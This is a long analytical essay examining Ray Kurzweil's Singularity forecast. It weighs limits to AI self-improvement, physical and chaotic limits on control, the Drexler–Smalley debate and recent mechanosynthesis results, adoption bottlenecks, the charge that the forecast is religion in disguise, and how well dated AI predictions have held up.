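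Even a real acceleration might be brief or limited to some kinds of work. If a program that does one part of the training already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast. AI may also speed up only the parts of its own development that a computer can check quickly. The slow parts would then limit the overall speed-up, just as experiments do in the speed-up formula. Cunningham and colleagues also note that AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work, so rapid progress in AI research would not necessarily bring rapid progress in biology.

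Companies can also keep the loop going by using the money that better AI earns to buy more chips. The number of AI chips worldwide has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but that growth depends on new factories and power stations. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that each one takes about one to three years to build, even without permit delays.

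## From knowing the laws to controlling matter

Kurzweil's fourth premise, that knowledge gives power over matter, has to hold for projects much larger than factories and power stations. He expects intelligence to turn the solar system's matter into computers in the 22nd century and eventually to decide whether the universe flies apart.

### Ten years' warning of an asteroid

Kurzweil's asteroid example shows how far knowledge can replace force. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid heading for the centre of the Earth. To make it miss, engineers have to shift its path by about the Earth's radius, 6,400 kilometres. If it is ten days away, they must change its speed by about 7.4 metres a second. With ten years' warning, 2 centimetres a second is enough, because a small change has longer to add up. (This treats the path as a straight line. On a real orbit the necessary push is often smaller still.)

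In September 2022 NASA tested the method on Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 150 metres wide. The 580-kilogram DART probe hit it at 6 kilometres a second and changed its speed by 2.7 millimetres a second.

The asteroids Kurzweil has in mind are much bigger. One 10 kilometres across weighs roughly 300,000 times as much as Dimorphos. Even with ten years' warning, deflecting it would take about two million probes like DART. Nuclear explosives would deliver a far bigger push per launch, and earlier warning would reduce the push required. Better knowledge therefore reduces the work of building rockets, but someone still has to do it.

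### Deutsch on what the laws allow

The physicist David Deutsch, one of the founders of quantum computing, defends the premise in its most general form in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people with the right knowledge can make any change to the physical world with a given amount of time and resources, unless the laws of nature forbid it. If the laws allowed a change that nobody could bring about, whatever they knew, the failure of every attempt would be a regularity in nature. Deutsch holds that every regularity has an explanation, which must be a law of nature or follow from one. So the laws would forbid the change after all.

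He applies this to intergalactic space, one of the emptiest places there is. He estimates that a cube of it the size of the solar system contains about a billion tonnes of matter, mostly hydrogen. People who knew how to collect the hydrogen and fuse it into heavier elements could use it for fuel and building material, and could live there.

The same reasoning helps Kurzweil's case within the solar system. To use most of the planetary matter there, a civilisation would have to take Jupiter apart. Overcoming the planet's gravity takes about 2 × 10^36 joules, which is the Sun's entire output for about 170 years, so a civilisation that had only sunlight would probably miss Kurzweil's date. If it knew how to fuse Jupiter's hydrogen, it could get the energy from about two-millionths of the planet's mass.

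Deutsch's argument doesn't establish which changes the laws forbid. He includes time and resources among the conditions, so a project that needs more energy than anyone can collect counts as forbidden under those conditions. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still think most of Kurzweil's forecast is impossible.

Even if the laws of physics allow a task, people may never find the knowledge it requires. Suppose someone encrypts a file with a random 512-bit key. The laws of physics allow the file to be opened, since anyone with the key can do it in a moment. But if the cipher has no weakness, a quantum computer would need about 10^77 steps to find the key. Lloyd's one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" would take about five billion billion years to perform them.

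A clever intruder would look for another way in, such as tricking the owner into revealing the key. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI is unlikely to break limits of this sort, including those on secret codes, and is more likely to find unexpected ways to make the assumptions behind them false. This is a fair defence of Kurzweil's word "effectively", but it applies only where there is another way in.

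Deutsch also disagrees with Kurzweil about where knowledge comes from. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people create it by guessing at explanations and then criticising the guesses, and that a program that can't do this won't gain the ability by running faster. AI systems that propose proofs and have a computer check them arguably do both already, at least in mathematics. Deutsch thinks people can already understand anything that any mind could, given enough time and memory, so a superintelligence would be quicker than people but not different in kind. His argument can be used to support the control premise, but he rejects the idea that computing power alone produces knowledge. He also thinks nobody can foresee the content of future discoveries, which is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's dated forecasts.

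### Shortcuts that may not exist

Kurzweil relies on similar reasoning when he discusses the speed of light, which would otherwise make the spread of intelligence very slow. In the 2002 talk, Kurzweil says of ways round it that "if there are ways, they'll be found", because intelligence can master any mechanism that is discovered. The reason he gives assumes that somebody has already discovered the mechanism. Even if we grant him the whole sentence, it doesn't support a forecast. The chance that a civilisation will use a shortcut is

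P(a shortcut exists) × P(the civilisation finds and masters it, if it exists).

Unlimited intelligence can guarantee that a civilization finds a way to use wormholes if physics permits it, but it can't change whether physics permits it. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that the universe permits usable wormholes should give Kurzweil's 300-year forecast at most a 1% chance.

It was equally true that if there were a way to build a perpetual motion machine, inventors would eventually find it. They tried for centuries, and in 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine their proposals. Physicists later worked out the laws of thermodynamics, which explain why every design had failed.

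The equations of general relativity allow shortcuts through space called wormholes, but keeping one open for a traveller to cross would require negative energy. Quantum theory permits tiny amounts of negative energy, but nobody knows whether it permits enough. Kurzweil also mentions experiments in which measuring one particle seems to affect a distant one instantly. He correctly adds that this effect transmits only randomness, so nobody can use it to send a message.

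The empty sky is a little evidence against shortcuts. If shortcuts exist and every advanced civilisation finds them, a single older civilisation anywhere in the universe could have filled our sky with its machines. If nothing travels faster than light, only an older civilisation close enough to have reached us could have done so. An empty sky is therefore more likely without shortcuts, unless humanity is alone in the universe, in which case the sky would be empty with or without them.

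### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Knowing the laws may also not give control over a chaotic system, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially until prediction fails. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out how quickly this happens in a simplified game. Three round disks of radius R sit in a triangle, a distance L apart, and the ball bounces between them without friction. The player wants to keep the ball between the disks for as long as possible.

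Suppose the ball is heading for a point a distance b to one side of a disk's centre. It hits the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. A second ball, whose path differs from the first by a tiny distance db, hits at an angle that differs by

dθ = db / (R cos θ).

Each ball leaves the disk at the same angle it arrived, so the two directions now differ by 2dθ. By the time the balls reach the next disk, they have travelled at least L and are at least 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1, the gap has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R. Heninger uses disks with a radius of 2 centimetres, 5 centimetres apart, so the gap grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

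If the player's uncertainty about the ball's starting position is the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, then after 12 bounces it is

5^12 × 10^−10 metres ≈ 2.4 centimetres.

This is larger than the disk's radius, so the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely lets the player predict only about 4.3 more bounces (ln 1,000 / ln 5). As with search depth in chess, multiplying the initial improvement by a given factor adds only a fixed number of steps.

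Heninger says that 12 bounces is the limit in principle for any intelligence, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from fixing the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom without making its speed less certain. This limit is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, the principle allows an uncertainty of about 10^−17 metres, which would take about 22 bounces to grow to 2.4 centimetres. The LIGO gravitational-wave detectors already register smaller movements in 40-kilogram mirrors. Vibrating atoms in the disks would probably spoil the prediction before 22 bounces. But the correction supports Heninger's main point, because measuring the position ten million times more precisely adds only ten bounces.

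Weather forecasters have met the same problem. They have extended the range of useful forecasts by roughly a day per decade, even in decades when the fastest supercomputers became about a thousand times more powerful. Most meteorologists think detailed forecasts will never reach much beyond two weeks.

### Steering without a long forecast

A player who is allowed to touch the ball during the game doesn't need to predict 12 bounces. Suppose a camera measures the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre. If nobody interferes, the error grows to more than a centimetre after three bounces and 6 centimetres after four. If a machine measures the ball after every bounce and accurately nudges it back on course, the error stays within about half a millimetre, and the machine can keep the ball between the disks indefinitely.

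This is feedback control, which people also use to ride bicycles, and it requires continual observation. Control engineers have proved, for simple models of unstable systems, that when errors grow fivefold per step, the controller needs at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of new information per step. That is very little information, but the controller needs it for as long as the game lasts.

Sensitivity to small differences can even help, because a small push can have a large effect. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers sent ISEE-3, a spacecraft that had been studying the solar wind, to a comet. It had too little fuel to get there by engine thrust alone, so they used small engine burns and five passes of the Moon.

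Another option is to avoid the chaos. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers, then aim for a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to the flippers. They score most of their points in parts of the table where they can predict the ball's path. People have built a civilisation in this way without being able to forecast next month's weather, so chaos is a poor argument that a superintelligence would be weak.

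It is a better argument against "any outcome". A mature hurricane releases heat at about 6 × 10^14 watts, roughly 170 times the average output of the world's power stations, so stopping one by force is unrealistic. Chaos implies that a small push weeks earlier could have sent the storm elsewhere, but choosing the right push would require predicting its effects weeks ahead, which chaos prevents. To steer hurricanes, a civilisation would therefore need sensors and machines spread over the oceans, making corrections every few hours or days. That may be possible one day, but it would take an enormous amount of equipment as well as intelligence.

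### Drexler and Smalley on molecular machines

Kurzweil expects the equipment to come from molecular nanotechnology, a proposed technology in which machines would build objects by placing atoms or molecules one by one. K. Eric Drexler described such machines, which he called assemblers, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), and worked out their physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). Kurzweil's *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003) describes an assembler as a tabletop unit that could make any physically possible, chemically stable product from a software description, for pennies a pound. Kurzweil admits that nobody had fully specified a design.

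An assembler would also have to copy itself. Drexler thinks a molecular machine could carry out about a million steps a second. A gram of carbon contains 5 × 10^22 atoms, so one machine placing an atom at each step would need 1.6 billion years to make a gram of diamond. A trillion machines would need about 14 hours, and one machine could become a trillion by doubling 40 times.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, argued in Scientific American in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. He wrote that between five and fifteen atoms move together in a typical chemical reaction, and that a machine would need a separate "finger" to control each one. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into such a small space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom bonded to a finger would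 not come off at the right moment. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes Smalley as saying that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

In 2003 Chemical & Engineering News published an exchange of letters between the two men, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler wrote that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules in the right position and let them react, much as enzymes and ribosomes do in cells. The other atoms would stay in place because they were bonded to their neighbours.

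Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water. Living things can make wood and bone that way, but not silicon crystals, steel or titanium. If Drexler's machines worked without water, they would need a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries", and Smalley asked him to explain it.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and would instead use conveyors and positioning devices to bring molecules together. Molecules in a liquid collide at random and can react with the wrong ones. A positioning device prevents this by bringing each molecule into contact only with the one it is meant to react with. Drexler compared the reliability he expected to that of computer switches.

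Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that just pushing two molecules together won't produce the reaction a chemist wants, any more than pushing a boy and a girl together will make them fall in love. Some reaction would occur, but usually the wrong one. He thought the list of reactions that worked reliably would be "very, very short".

Kurzweil sided with Drexler and argued that if Smalley were right, life would be impossible. That is a good answer to the claim that molecular machines can't build anything precisely, but Smalley had already accepted that they can in water. He doubted that they could in dry conditions with materials such as silicon and diamond, and living cells provide no example of that.

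### Eighteen carbon atoms in the shape of an X

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has since tried some of this dry chemistry. Its researchers include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have worked on Drexler's ideas for decades. The company uses a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally images a surface by moving a sharp metal tip over it and measuring the tiny current across the gap. Such a tip is an unreliable tool because researchers rarely know exactly how the atoms at its end are arranged.

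The company's researchers reverse the microscope's usual arrangement. They scatter specially designed molecules over a silicon surface, where some stand upright on three legs, and move a flat piece of silicon above them. Each upright molecule serves as both the microscope's tip and a tool for changing the silicon above it.

One of these tools carries a pair of carbon atoms capped by a protective iodine atom. A voltage removes the cap, leaving the carbon ready to react. The researchers position the flat silicon over the tool, turn off the voltage and bring the two surfaces together in steps of 50 picometres, less than the width of an atom, until the carbon bonds to the silicon. When they pull the surfaces apart, the carbon stays on the silicon if its bond to the tool breaks first. Smalley expected a finger to be too sticky to let go at this point.

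In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) report that they placed carbon where they wanted it in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). They first covered the silicon with hydrogen, then removed two hydrogen atoms at each target so that the carbon had only one good place to attach. They arranged nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. They also attached a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four atoms.

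Building two of these chains side by side takes four placements, which had success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%. Together, these rates give about a 70% chance of finishing without a mistake. At 93% per step, a structure that takes 1,000 steps would come out perfect less than once in 10^29 attempts. Unless the machine could find and repair its mistakes, it could make only about one error in every 1.4 million steps to have an even chance of making a million-step part perfectly.

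Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same tool on bare silicon, where it was much less reliable. It left its carbon on the surface in 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The researchers had calculated how strongly the carbon binds to the tool and to the silicon, but the two energies differed by less than 1%, too little for them to predict which bond would break.

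They then designed a tool for removing silicon atoms. They shortened the legs and replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with a carbon atom, which forms a stronger bond. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 degrees above absolute zero and in all 100 at 77 degrees. Even after 163 successes, the true failure rate could still be about 2%, but the improvement is striking. Some operations left a loose silicon atom on the surface, and the researchers could correct this error simply by picking up the atom in another operation.

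*Mechanosynthesis*, an article in a cryonics newsletter, concludes that the fat and sticky fingers proved to be design problems in these systems rather than fundamental barriers. Cryonics companies freeze the dead in the hope that future technology will revive them, so the article comes from people who badly want Drexler to be right. On this point the evidence supports them, because chemists can direct a reaction to a chosen spot without water or enzymes and can make the reaction reliable by redesigning the tool.

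Smalley's list of reactions is still short, however. The reactions add carbon pairs or remove atoms of hydrogen or silicon, at very low temperatures and in a near-perfect vacuum. All the results come from preprints by one company. No machine in these experiments makes another machine. The largest pattern has 18 carbon atoms, while a gram of diamond has 50 billion trillion. Kurzweil's forecast of tabletop assemblers in the 2020s will almost certainly fail.

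More intelligence would help with some of what remains. Better calculations could have predicted how the first tool would behave, and a superintelligence might design hundreds of tools in the time chemists take to design one. Drexler also suggested in 2003 that engineers could start with proteins and use them to build better machines, and AI has recently made protein design much easier. But a person or robot still has to make and test each new tool.

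### Capability and power

Even with a working design for an assembler, a superintelligence would need a laboratory, materials, electricity and, in most countries, permission to build it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability (what it can do) from its power (how far it can change its environment). People today have much the same brains as people thousands of years ago, but their tools and institutions give them far more power.

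*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that an AI model on its own only produces outputs. Whether it can act independently or use resources depends on the tools, permissions and organisations around it, so nobody can infer these abilities from how general the model is.

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their argument in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. New technology passes through four stages: researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better method removes only the first limit. They report that almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century,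 although everyone can see the harm the delay does. They conclude that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

Their critics reply that a capable enough system could deal with the outside limits too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out their view that future systems would adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that hold up their own use. The slow spread of electricity or computers would then be a poor guide, because these systems could advise a factory owner on how to rearrange the factory, which a dynamo could not do. A superintelligence could also earn money, hire people and argue for changes in the law.

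This reply is strong against limits that depend on human decisions, such as permission and adoption, because a system good at persuasion or business might obtain them quickly. It is weaker against limits on materials and energy, because a system that could pay for a power station would still have to wait for builders to finish it. Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also a recommendation that the limits should be outside the system. A government or company that gave an AI system money, machines and broad permissions would remove the limits their argument relies on.

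They have become slightly more open to being wrong. In an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan says that even self-improving AI would follow the usual pattern of slow adoption. A footnote to the September 2025 restatement concedes that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if such self-improvement is achieved. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture outline from July 2026, Narayanan (2026) calls the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". He has not changed his mind, though, since he says in the same outline that he is not losing sleep over self-improving AI.

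Slow adoption matters most for Kurzweil's nearer dates. If hospitals, regulators and patients take 30 years to accept a brain implant, people will not merge with machines by 2045, even if engineers have a working implant in the 2030s. The same delay would hardly affect a forecast about filling the universe, which depends far more on whether anything can travel faster than light.

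## The charge that the story is religion in technical language

The objections about light speed, missing data and slow hospitals concern particular steps in Kurzweil's argument, but some critics reject the whole story. They see it as a techno-transcendence narrative, in which technology frees humanity from material limits such as death, scarcity and physical confinement. They think people believe it for much the same reasons that people believe in religions.

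These critics charge that the story descends from religion, that people believe it because they are afraid to die, that its promised date keeps moving or can't be checked, and that it diverts money and attention from present harms. Each charge needs different evidence, and a critic could be right about any one of them and wrong about the rest.

### A pattern older than computers

The historian David Noble made the fullest case for a religious origin in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). Early Christian thinkers such as Augustine thought practical crafts gave comfort in a fallen world but did nothing for salvation. Noble argues that this changed from the ninth century, when the philosopher John Scotus Eriugena wrote that the crafts belonged to humanity's original likeness to God. Invention could then help restore what Adam had lost. Noble follows the idea through medieval monks and Francis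 Bacon to the twentieth century, where he finds it among rocket engineers, genetic engineers, and AI researchers who hoped to free the mind from the mortal body. He thinks this idea has made technologists careless of ordinary human needs.

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found that both divide the world into good and bad, express a feeling of being trapped on the wrong side, and promise that a perfect world will soon replace this one and that people will live there in purified bodies. In Kurzweil's books, the bad side is the slow brain and the body that wears out, and the universe that "wakes up" in his sixth epoch takes the place of heaven. Geraci is mostly describing the pattern, not condemning it, though he adds that such promises help researchers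 win prestige and funding.

Kurzweil's forecast clearly resembles a religious story. *God in the Machine*, a digest of an essay by Meghan O'Gieblyn on Kurzweil's ideas and theology, summarises it as one in which people escape disease and ageing, turn the Earth into a paradise and then move out into space. The digest appears on Kurzweil's own website, the Kurzweil Library, so he is evidently not hiding the comparison.

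But parts of the pattern fit many stories, including some that came true. The campaign against smallpox had an ancient evil, a decisive struggle and a promised world without the disease, and smallpox was eradicated by 1980. The pattern also fits opposite forecasts about AI. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* compares fears that superintelligence will destroy humanity with the biblical war of Gog and Magog, a last trial before redemption. If resembling scripture counted against a forecast, it would count against Kurzweil's forecast and also against forecasts that he is leading everyone to disaster.

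A critic who claims that Kurzweil's ideas come from religion, and don't just resemble it, has to show how they reached him. For example, the Orthodox Christian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov taught in nineteenth-century Moscow that humanity had a duty to resurrect all its dead ancestors by scientific means. Kurzweil hopes to do this for his father, but that doesn't show that he got the idea from Fedorov.

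In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker finds more recent precedents for the story. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), mathematicians build a mechanical brain that helps them design a better one, and after ten such steps the machines run the world economy. John W. Campbell had used the same idea in a 1932 story. A net.wars review of Becker's book, also titled *More Everything Forever* (2025), includes the reviewer's memory of a friend, who would now be 93, saying that he first read about living long enough to live forever when he was about eight. That would have been around 1940, before Kurzweil was born.

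Even a complete history of its religious origins wouldn't show whether the forecast is true. Kepler was drawn to a Sun-centred universe partly because he saw the Sun as an image of God the Father, but he was still right that the planets orbit it in ellipses. The charge does weaken one argument for the Singularity, which is that so many clever people expect it. If they absorbed the hope from their culture before looking at any evidence, their agreement is weaker evidence for the forecast.

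Kurzweil answered the charge of faith in *The Singularity Is Near*. He accepted that his forecast has apparent similarities to religious ones, but wrote that he hadn't been looking for a substitute for religion. He began studying technology trends to time his inventions, because a product has to suit the world in which it will go on sale. He is still happy for his forecast to serve some of religion's purposes. In the book's dialogue with Bill Gates, he says that "we need a new religion", since a main role of the old ones was to rationalise death. He adds that a universe saturated with intelligence would be about as close to God as he can imagine.

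### Lanier on treating the world as software

Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, objects more to what he calls "cybernetic totalism" than to the story's origins. Cybernetic totalism is a view of reality that he thinks makes the story seem inevitable. Its followers believe that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality and that people are nothing more than such patterns. They also think that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant, that something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity, and that faster chips will make software better as well as quicker. Anyone who accepts these five beliefs can easily come to a sixth, that matter will become as easy to rewrite as a computer's memory. Lanier calls this sixth belief an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world.

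Lanier thinks the mistake is confusing ideal computers with real ones. An ideal computer runs any program perfectly, while real software breaks after a small change. In 1990, his laptop took about an hour to index his files. In 2000, his far faster laptop took all night, because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. He expected the same trouble with living things and materials. An engineer might in principle program DNA or molecular machines to do almost anything, but making them do one particular complicated thing without side effects would remain very hard.

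Lanier also wrote that there was no evidence people could write software that could design its own successors. That claim has held up badly, because AI systems that nobody wrote line by line now do part of the work of AI research. His warning about matter has held up much better, and the work of the chemists who placed 18 carbon atoms on silicon supports it.

In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil rejects Lanier's label and accuses him of "engineer's pessimism", which means being too absorbed in today's difficulties to see the long-term trend. He says that in 1985 biochemists had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and were sceptical of a plan to finish in 15 years. At a constant pace the work would have taken 10,000 years, but if the amount they read had doubled every year, they would have finished in the fourteenth. This answers Lanier well on speed but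 less well on control, because biologists who can read a genome in a day still don't know what much of it does.

Lanier and Kurzweil agree more than the titles of their essays suggest. Lanier admits that he relies on faith when he denies computers the moral standing of people. Kurzweil agrees that no instrument can detect consciousness, and says this leaves a role for philosophy, "which we sometimes call religion".

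### Fifty boxes

Becker is the most forceful critic of Kurzweil's motives, and much of the evidence about them comes from Kurzweil himself. His father, a conductor, died of a heart attack in 1970 at 57, when Kurzweil was 22. Kurzweil has kept 50 boxes of his father's letters, music and bills. He expects an AI to combine them with DNA from the grave and memories that tiny robots collect from living people's brains, and produce a program that talks like his father. He says he can make a case that it would be "more like my father than my father would be". In the magazine profile *When Humans & Machines Merge*, Kushner reports that Kurzweil is open about how his father's death has driven him.

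Becker quotes Max More, a founder of the Extropians, a futurist movement of the 1990s, as saying that a "need for transcendence" is deeply built into humanity. Truthdig's *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, a favorable review of Becker's book, presents fear of death as the motive for the whole vision.

Critics and defenders agree that Kurzweil wants to defeat death. But a woman who becomes a heart surgeon because her father died of heart disease may still be an excellent judge of heart conditions. Critics have to show that the wish to defeat death has biased the forecasts before they can count it against them. If it has, the predicted dates should depend on how long each forecaster has left to live.

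### Saved just in time

In 1993 Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had looked up everyone she could find who had publicly predicted that people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and plotted the predicted dates against the years in which the forecasters would turn 70. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the dates matched in every case. Maes never published the study and didn't keep the data.

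Kevin Kelly turned her observation into a general rule in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). He named the point after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same tendency in forecasts about other technologies. It is the latest date at which a prediction can come true while its author is still alive. Kelly proposed that most favourable predictions about future technology fall before it.

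Kelly's law is much weaker than Maes's finding. Maes claimed that the predicted dates fell at the end of a normal life, while Kelly claimed only that they fall somewhere within it. A 40-year-old who hopes to live to 100 fits Kelly's version by predicting any date in the next 60 years. To test the idea, Kelly collected predictions of the Singularity. Only about half, rather than most, fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming that everyone lived to 100. Some of his data were also poor, because he recorded single years for people who had given wide ranges.

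Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, ran a better test on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly from 30 years before death to 30 years after it, about 9 would have fallen in that range. *AI timeline predictions*, a blog post on the same data, says that people of about 50 may be slightly more likely to expect AI just within their lifetimes, but calls this a very weak effect.

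AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a simpler check. If people predicted that AI would arrive just in time to save them, a 30-year-old who expects to die at 80 would predict it in 50 years, and a 65-year-old would predict it in 15. Age and predicted waiting time would then have a strong negative correlation. The correlation was actually −0.017, so age explains about 0.03% of the variation.

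This result counts against the motive charge but doesn't refute it. As AI Impacts points out, human-level AI doesn't in itself save anyone from dying. Fear of death might still affect forecasts of mind copying or the Singularity, which Maes and Kelly looked at, and nobody has tested those forecasts on a good set of data.

Armstrong and Sotala did find another pattern. Over a third of the predictions put AI roughly 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were made. One explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too far away for anyone to prove it wrong before the forecaster retires. That would also be a bias, but it would come from career interests rather than the prospect of death.

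They also reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, but this was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a spreadsheet column. The column recorded how people had reached a prediction, not whether they were experts, and several people, including Kurzweil, were in both groups. When Armstrong sorted the data by occupation, 54% of the predictions by researchers working on general AI were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. Enthusiasm may shorten forecasts, or people who expect general AI soon may choose to work on it.

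Kurzweil doesn't fit either pattern very well. His 2029 date was 30 years away when he published it in 1999, and his Singularity was 40 years away in 2005. An American man of his age in 2005 could expect to live to about 80, but he will be 97 in 2045. The Technium reports that he was taking 250 pills a day to try to live until then. His forecast about ageing fits the motive charge much better. At the South by Southwest festival in 2024, when he was 76, he said that by 2029 medicine would give back a full year of life for each year that passed, at least for people who were diligent about their health. That date is well within the life expectancy of a man of 76. His own life depends on this forecast, though one forecast by one man can't establish a law.

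### What has happened to the dates

Kelly predicts in The Technium that the Singularity will be "always 'near' but never arriving". To support that charge, a critic has to show either that the predicted date is postponed whenever it gets close or that no possible event would prove the forecast wrong.

The predicted dates have certainly shifted across the movement as a whole. According to Becker, I. J. Good wrote in 1962 that a computer able to design a better computer would probably exist by 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1993 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within 30 years, but it had not arrived by the end of 2023. These were different people, though, and each gave a testable date.

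Kurzweil has kept his two main dates, and at least one of them can be checked, unlike an article of faith. He has predicted since 1999 that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, which means that judges questioning it by text can't tell it from a person. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 on it, with the winnings going to charity. The rules call for three judges to interview a computer and three people for two hours each. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and also has to seem at least as human as two of the three people. In 2025 researchers in San Diego found that judges picked a language model as the human in 73% of five-minute tests, though a two-hour test is far harder.

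His other dated forecasts have done worse the further ahead they reach. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes his 1999 book among its five case studies. Armstrong had asked volunteers to grade the book's predictions for 2009, and they rated fewer than half as true or mostly true. When he later repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, volunteers rated more than half as plainly false. In 2009 Kurzweil also said that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40. Becker remarks that this "doesn't seem to have worked out", and says Kurzweil declined to be interviewed for Becker's book.

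The date for beating ageing may be slipping too. In March 2024 Kurzweil said 2029, and in October 2025 he said about 2032. If he meant the same thing both times, his date became three years later in 19 months. But a single change doesn't establish a trend, and he may have meant the first date for diligent people and the second for everyone else.

Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 looks much less eccentric than it once did. He often recalls that most of the experts at a Stanford conference on the prediction thought it would take about a century. When Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. Forecasts published in 2026 range from the next two or three years to about 2050. Much of the spread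 comes from differing definitions, since passing a fixed set of tests is easier than outperforming nearly every professional at nearly every job. Kurzweil's date is towards the early end of this range but well inside it, and no religious explanation can account for why experts have moved towards it.

The Singularity itself is harder to check. Becker quotes Kurzweil as saying that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold, The New Republic quotes "many millions-fold" from his 2024 book, and in his 2025 lecture he said a millionfold. These figures differ by up to a factor of a thousand, but because intelligence has no agreed unit, nobody could tell in 2045 which was right. When Kushner asked whether he could be wrong, Kurzweil allowed only that it might take "a few years longer". Kelly suspects that people will eventually look back and call some other set of changes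 the Singularity. The charge of untestability is therefore largely fair to the 2045 forecast, though largely unfair to the 2029 one. Nobody now alive could check the prediction that the universe will wake up unless they lived far longer than people do today.

### Money and attention

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle, seven movements that they consider closely related, from transhumanism to longtermism. The S stands for singularitarianism, the expectation of a Singularity. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, the paper aims to explain how artificial general intelligence, or AGI, became such an important goal for the AI industry.

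Gebru and Torres trace the goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, not to Christianity. One real link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that discriminatory attitudes survive among people trying to build AGI, whose systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power. They say talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies avoid accountability. They want researchers to give up on a machine that is supposed to know everything and instead build systems for defined tasks, for which people can develop safety procedures.

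Becker's political complaint is that these visions divert attention from global warming, inequality and the risk of nuclear war, a point also made in Science News' review of his book, *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*. Singularity Weblog's *Adam Becker on More Everything Forever and Big Tech’s Future Myths* quotes him as calling AI overlords and colonies on Mars "distractions from the present". The journalist David Z. Morris adds that a huge share of money and talent has gone into the quest for AGI, which he thinks has a good chance of being a dead end.

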